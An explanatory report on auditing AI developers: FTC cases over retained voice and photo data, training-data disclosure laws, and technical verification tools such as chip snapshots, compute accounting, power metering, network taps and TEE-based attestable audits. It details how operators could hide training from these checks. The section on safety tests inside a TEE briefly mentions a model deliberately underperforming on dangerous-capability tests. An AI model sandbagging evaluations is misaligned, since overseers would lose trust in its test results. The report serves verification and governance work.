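The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. In its case against Amazon over the Alexa voice assistant, the FTC obtained details of Amazon's internal systems that users could not check.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon told users they could delete their voice recordings, but until mid-2019 it deleted only the audio. It kept the transcripts in other databases and used them to improve its products. When a user chose "delete recording", the play button and the text disappeared from the screen, which suggested that Amazon had deleted the transcript too.

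Amazon had a similar problem with location data. In February 2018 it discovered that users' deletion requests did not remove copies in secondary storage. It wrongly marked the problem as corrected in October 2018, realised its mistake in April 2019, and took corrective action that September. It then found further deletion errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022. Amazon seems to have been more careless than deceitful here, although the FTC also alleges that employees regularly used the retained location data to improve Alexa.

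A SOC 2 test of the main database's deletion job could easily have missed both failures.

The case began in May 2019, when the advocacy groups Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy complained to the FTC about Amazon's voice collection practices, according to MediaPost's *FTC Fines Amazon $25M Over Children's Voice Recordings*. The FTC sent Amazon its first formal demand for information that July. The public did not get the full history of the location errors until the FTC filed its own complaint in May 2023, more than five years after Amazon first noticed them.

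Amazon settled the FTC's allegations without admitting or denying them and agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty. It had to delete the voice and location data that users had asked it to delete, along with children's information from inactive profiles. It also could not use the deleted data to create or improve any "data product", a term that covers models and derived data. However, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) explicitly exempts data products made before the deletion, so Amazon could keep using models already trained on the recordings.

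### Everalbum had to delete its models

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, faced a stricter settlement in 2021. NBC News' *Millions of people uploaded photos to the Ever app* (2019) had revealed that the company used customers' photos to develop facial recognition tools. Everalbum had added a brief reference to this in its privacy policy only after a reporter contacted it.

The FTC also alleged that Everalbum broke a promise to delete the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts. Until at least October 2019, the company had not deleted any of them. It had also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to train its models.

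Everalbum's settlement with the FTC required it to delete the photos and videos from deactivated accounts, the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) of people who had not expressly consented to their use, and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. One FTC commissioner called the deletion of models an "important course correction" from earlier settlements, according to the Harvard journal JOLT Digest.

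Deleting a model takes away what the company gained, which a fine may not do. The FTC can't prove that no copy survives, but it can threaten the company with penalties for each violation of a final order. A former employee who knows of a hidden copy can also report it.

### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC began a consumer protection inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026, and a spokesperson confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands are each more than 50 pages long. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and documents about privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 15 October 2026).

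Eleven days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, but does not name them.

The inquiry focuses on safety incidents, and none of these reports describes an accusation that either company broke a promise about training or retention. It matters to customers because the FTC can compare a company's marketing and privacy policies with its internal documents. That comparison exposed Amazon's failures, but the public complaint came nearly four years after the first demand.

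### How much the disclosure laws reveal

Two laws now require AI developers to publish information about their training data even when no one is investigating them. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content using an official template. The provider must state in it whether it trained on users' interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other services.

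California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. They must list the datasets' sources or owners, give the number of data points (a range is allowed), and state whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material.

Neither law requires a provider to say whether it trained on a particular customer's data. A provider that trains on chats from a hundred million consumer accounts but excludes a million business accounts would correctly answer "yes" to the EU's question about user data. A business customer can't tell from that answer whether the exclusion worked. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes datasets only by category, so it doesn't show this either.

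A "no" would be more useful because it would be a public statement about the whole model, and a regulator could punish the provider if it were false. It would still be unclear whether "user data" included synthetic examples derived from conversations.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets individuals in the EU ask a company whether it holds their personal data and request a copy. A request could reveal a retained chat that is still linked to their account name. It works less well for de-identified data, because a company that can no longer tell whose data it holds may not have to search for it. It may also miss a mathematical idea, which is not personal data merely because someone thought of it.

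### Should the provider have to prove its innocence?

In an ordinary civil case, the customer has to show that misuse is more likely than not. Suppose the probability that a provider trained on a document rises from 5% to 17% after a weak membership test. The customer would lose, even though only the provider can settle the question by searching the dataset.

Several proposals would change this for copyright holders. The TRAIN Act, a US Senate bill from Peter Welch, would let someone with a good-faith belief that a developer had used their work obtain a subpoena for its training records. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would create a similar presumption when a sign such as the model's output makes it plausible that a protected work was used. Axel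 Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed a presumption against providers that fail to meet transparency duties.

These proposals could help some customers with private prompts, because copyright can cover unpublished drafts too. But copyright protects the wording of a proof, not the mathematical idea behind it. To cover disputes like those of Buckmaster and Thom, lawmakers would need a rule based on the provider's promise about data use.

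Supporters of a broader presumption against providers can point out that the provider has nearly all the evidence and can produce it at much lower cost. The present rule may reward poor record-keeping, since a company with no training records has little to hand over. US courts can already presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to a party that intentionally destroyed it, but only if the party had a duty to preserve it for litigation. A broader presumption would give providers a reason to keep training records from the start.

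The most serious objection to making providers prove their whole promise is that even an honest provider can't prove it had no undeclared training runs, so every provider would lose. A workable rule would have to define sufficient evidence, such as an independent search of the datasets used to train a named model, together with sworn testimony that no other run used the customer's data.

Providers could also face many false claims. If a million customers of an honest provider ran a test with a 1% false positive rate, about 10,000 of them could demand its records. A canary test with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would reduce that to about 100. Competitors could exploit a low threshold for access to learn how a rival trains its models, which is a good reason to give the records to a neutral expert rather than the claimant.

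It seems providers could defend themselves against training claims without storing more customer data. The customer can supply the disputed text, and the expert can search the training set for it, so the provider has to keep the training set but not every prompt it received. For a claim about secret storage, there is no equivalent dataset to search, so shifting the burden of proof would mostly decide who loses when neither side can prove anything.

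## How far do these tools carry over to auditing AI training in general?

Regulators and foreign governments may want to check broader claims about an AI developer, such as how much computation a training run used, which data and methods went into it, whether the model on sale is the one that passed its safety tests, and whether the developer hid any runs. The tools described so far can support claims about declared runs and tested models. To look for hidden runs, an auditor also has to find and count the chips.

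| Tool | What an auditor could use it for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Planted canaries | Showing that a run used a particular dataset | No evidence about computation or methods |
| Membership inference | Comparing the declared data with the finished weights | Weak for text that appeared only once |
| Remote attestation | Showing that the deployed model is the tested one, or which program carried out a run | Covers only the machines that report |
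| Proofs of erasure | Showing that spare memory holds no undeclared model | The auditor must know how much memory there is |
| Unlearning verification | Checking that a developer followed a procedure for removing banned data | The finished weights cannot confirm it |
| Training records | Showing a declared run's data, methods and computation | Undeclared runs |
| Chip registers, inspections and meters | Limiting how much hidden training could have happened | Small runs |

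An auditor can also tolerate more undetected computation than a customer can. A provider breaks a promise not to train on customer data if it uses a single document in a single run, but a treaty might ban only runs above, say, $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The auditor can then ignore any hidden computation too small to add up to such a run.

### Snapshots and chip inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to detect large training runs that break agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme works as follows:

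1. Governments track every AI chip from the factory to its owner and keep a directory of who has which.
2. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly pauses it, copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory, and records a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints, and gives the inspectors hashes of it.
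4. Inspectors pick chips at random and either visit them or have the owner send them to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read its recorded hashes and look for tampering.
5. For each snapshot, the owner must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The inspectors replay parts of it on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the developer's data stays secret.

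The weights in a snapshot act as a fingerprint of the training that produced them. Even if each weight could take only two values, a piece of the snapshot containing a million weights would have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions, so a false transcript would not produce the right one by chance.

Inspectors don't have to visit every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. Suppose that a share $q$ of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run lasting $T$ days, and that each chip saves $f$ snapshots a day on average. The chance that at least one of $s$ randomly chosen chips holds a snapshot from the run is

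$$1-\big(1-q\,(1-e^{-fT})\big)^s.$$

With one snapshot every ten days, a 30-day run leaves a trace on 95% of the chips it uses. If a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for 30 days, inspecting 24 chips gives a 91% chance of catching it.

Smaller runs take many more inspections. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check each year for a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end, assuming chips as fast as NVIDIA's H100:

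| Size of the run | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| $10^{25}$ operations | 771 | 77,200 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would be enough to detect a $10^{25}$ FLOP training run anywhere in the world. This assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections a year per inspector. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors on the same assumptions. That still seems affordable for an international agency.

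Checking the transcripts is the harder problem. A developer that broke the rules knows how it trained the model, and might pay for as much computing again to construct an innocent-looking history. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, so that a developer can't pass off one long run as several short ones. The developer could also commit to its training data before anyone knows when the chips will take their snapshots. It is unclear how to make that commitment for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data as it trains. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem. With newer training records, such as Liu and Sharma's, updates are checked during the run, but only on much smaller models.

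The scheme would also have to exempt some chips. AI chips also run climate simulations and other scientific programs, and Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish these from training. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Progress on the hardware has been slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies on-chip meters, proofs of training and hardware off-switches as still in research and development.

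### Accounting for every chip-hour

An auditor can also check how a data centre used its total computation, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what each chip did, and the auditor checks it, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

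Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing an effective $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform

$$10^4 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (2.6 \times 10^6) \approx 10^{25} \text{ operations}.$$

If a set of chips can perform at most $10^{25}$ operations in a month and the auditor can account for 99% of them, at most $10^{23}$ remain unexplained. That rules out a hidden training run of close to $10^{25}$ operations on those chips during that month.

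Now suppose that the operator secretly fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens of customer data. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the job needs

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^9 = 6 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}.$$

This job uses about 0.006% of the month's computation, or two and a half minutes of the whole data centre's time. The unexplained 1% has room for about 170 such jobs. To rule out even one, the auditor would have to explain more than 99.994% of the chip-hours.

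Chip inspections would not help much either, because the operator could do the fine-tuning on 32 chips in about 13 hours. If it owned 100,000 chips and inspectors checked 24 of them, the chance of finding a snapshot from the job would be about 0.04%.

An operator could avoid even this small risk by replacing some of the text in a declared run with the customer data. The run would take the same amount of computation, so the compute accounts would still balance. Only a check on the data itself could expose the misuse.

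The proposed agreements aren't designed to catch training runs as small as the fine-tuning job. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which limit computation. The thresholds for banning training range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, and the lowest threshold for monitoring is $10^{22}$, about 17 times the computation used in the fine-tuning job.

### Can an electricity meter expose hidden work?

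Auditors need an independent check on the register. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power meter alone is a weak check, even though every operation takes energy.

On an NVIDIA A100, one operation in a common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. The meter measures only total energy, so the auditor has to allow for operations at the high end of that range. An operator can arrange for the declared operations to use less and put the difference toward hidden work, which can use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation in a faster format. Each declared operation can therefore hide about two others, as long as the chip has time to perform them.

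In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the faster format fits more operations into the same time. This is an upper limit, and the true maximum is probably lower, since the least demanding hidden operations in the experiment multiplied zeros and would not train anything. However, the team also constructed a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of normal capacity.

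With tighter restrictions, such as letting the auditor rerun the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. That would be useful against a large secret run, but 5.9% is still about 1,000 times the size of the fine-tuning job.

More detailed electrical measurements might reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an NVIDIA H200. The recordings include training hidden on a machine whose operator had declared only that it was answering prompts.

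### Finding undeclared data centres

Accounting also fails if the auditor doesn't know a data centre exists. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this is roughly the smallest site outsiders can usually detect. At that scale, a data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look unusual on such a small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

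A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and hotels, and a site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. At the speed assumed above, those 100 chips could finish the fine-tuning job in about four hours.

These limits apply when nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Researchers have used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips held by a single owner could perform about $10^{27}$ operations in a month.

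### Recording the data that enters and leaves

Some of the 2026 proposals put the monitoring equipment outside the chips, so that the auditor doesn't have to trust the chip maker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching network taps to every data cable between a cluster and the outside world, to hash everything that passes through. The auditor can later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to send the original data to a verification facility designed to keep that data private.

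A log like this could also help with disputes over customer data. If the taps were in place before any customer data reached a training cluster, the operator would have to account for everything that went in, including paraphrases made elsewhere. But Cankaya and colleagues don't cover undeclared chips, so the operator could still train on the data at another site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers taps between servers inside a cluster, which would log random samples of the traffic. Tapping the connections between a chip and its memory would be far harder, because they carry terabytes of data per second. Taps that can also send data might let an auditor fill most of a cluster's memory with known data, such as random numbers, and confirm that it is there. This is the erasure test for small devices on a larger scale. Unlike a customer, an inspector inside the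 building can count the memory modules.

The sampled proofs of training that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would also depend on an auditor's network device. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts with existing AI chips. Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form, but the system depends on strict physical security.

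*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes adding to AI chips a processor that can verify and enforce rules about how the chips are used. Outsiders could audit this processor. This approach could eventually reduce the number of inspectors needed, but it would do little about the millions of chips companies have already installed.

### Safety tests inside a TEE

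A developer may not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor may not want to give the developer its test questions, because the developer could train on them. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a trusted execution environment (TEE) receives both and keeps each side's files secret from the other:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the code that scores the answers.
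2. A TEE starts from a public software image and proves this by remote attestation. The developer sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests.
3. The TEE runs the tests and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model and the tests. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When a user later sends a prompt, another TEE loads the model and checks that its hash matches the one in the log. The user receives the answer with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score.

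The last step lets users check that the model they are using is the one that passed the test. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to prototyping something similar called "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could tie them to a particular set of weights.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on a CPU rather than a GPU. They ran three tests, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic content, with 500 prompts each.

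| | In the enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Dividing the enclave's cost by the GPU's gives a ratio of about 48. The paper gives 21.7, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. A test that produces a million tokens would cost $58 and take more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and under an hour and a half on the GPU.

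Most of the overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. It could well be lower, since measured slowdowns on NVIDIA's protected GPUs have been below 40%.

The TEE can certify that the tested model is a compressed copy of the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In this experiment, their scores on the knowledge test differed by 7.5 percentage points. If users get the full model, the published score only approximates that model's score.

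A signed test result is only as informative as the test. Hiding the questions from the developer makes cheating harder, because the developer can't tailor its training data to them. But a model that deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities would still get a validly signed result with a misleading score. The signed result also doesn't cover how the developer trained the model.

Both sides have to trust the TEE's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the result from hardware it trusts. This makes a false score less likely but a leak more likely, because breaking any one TEE would expose the weights and the questions.

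### What makes an auditor's job easier or harder?

Inspectors can enter the building, count the chips and look for tampering. Shavit argued that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways its owner could hardly hide from an inspector. The memory attacks of 2025 weaken this argument, because an operator could extract a key, remove the added circuit board and leave the processor intact. Inspectors would therefore need seals or cameras to detect such attacks between visits.

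Governments also have legal powers that customers lack. They can require developers to keep training transcripts, protect employees who report hidden sites, and treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. They can also keep some of their tests secret, so that a developer that has to commit to its transcript before the tests can't be sure that a forgery will pass. Shavit notes that the IAEA does not reveal all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

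Replaying a sample of the training also works much better for an auditor than for a customer, because hiding a large forbidden run takes many false entries in the record, any of which the sample might catch, while hiding one document may take only one.

The opponents can be far more capable, though. A government that wants to cheat could pressure a chip maker, insert a back door into the firmware, or combine chips from several companies so that each contributes only a small share. To counter pooling, Shavit proposes monitoring all owners as if they were one, which takes many more inspections and is practical only for the largest runs.

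Secrecy is another obstacle. A developer might let an inspector count its chips but refuse to show its data or training methods, and a government might refuse to let a rival's inspectors into a data centre that also does military work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing either side to expose its secrets. But most of these designs still need a secure place to replay the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

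### Demand for verification, and the case against TEEs

Demand for these tools has grown as more people call for slowing AI development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let the two countries slow down together without having to trust each other. Amodo has a commercial interest, since it supplied the sensors for the H200 measurements. Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* reached a broadly similar conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finding that countries could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would need major investment first.

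TEEs are attractive for auditing AI training because companies already sell them and they can protect both sides' secrets. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes them as promising but doubts that their security assumptions are acceptable for a treaty.

An attestation covers only one protected virtual machine. A host could run approved software in that machine and do secret work in a second one, and every report from the first would still be true. If the host diverted 1% of the capacity of 10,000 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, the secret work would reach $10^{24}$ operations in less than four months. An auditor would therefore still need to account for all of the chips' time.

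Outsiders also can't easily check the hardware. Anyone who controls a chip maker's signing keys can sign a false report without owning the chip it supposedly came from. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so the Chinese government would have good reason to doubt an agreement that relied on their signatures. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single existing technique protects chips well enough against tampering during production.

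Others object to giving governments this kind of control. A system that lets only approved programs run could enforce a treaty, but a government could later use it to monitor people or decide what software they may use. Shavit tries to limit this risk by excluding personal computers.

Supporters reply that chip security can improve, and that customer demand for private AI services already gives companies a reason to improve it. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to adopt Caliptra, an open design for the component that anchors a chip's security. Open designs let outsiders look for back doors, but they don't show that a factory built the chip as designed. They also don't stop an operator with physical access from attacking the memory.

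Rivals in a treaty would be safer using TEEs mainly to keep secrets during an inspection, and relying on chip counts, network logs and replayed training for evidence of compliance. Someone who broke a TEE could then steal confidential data, but would still have to account for any missing chip-hours.
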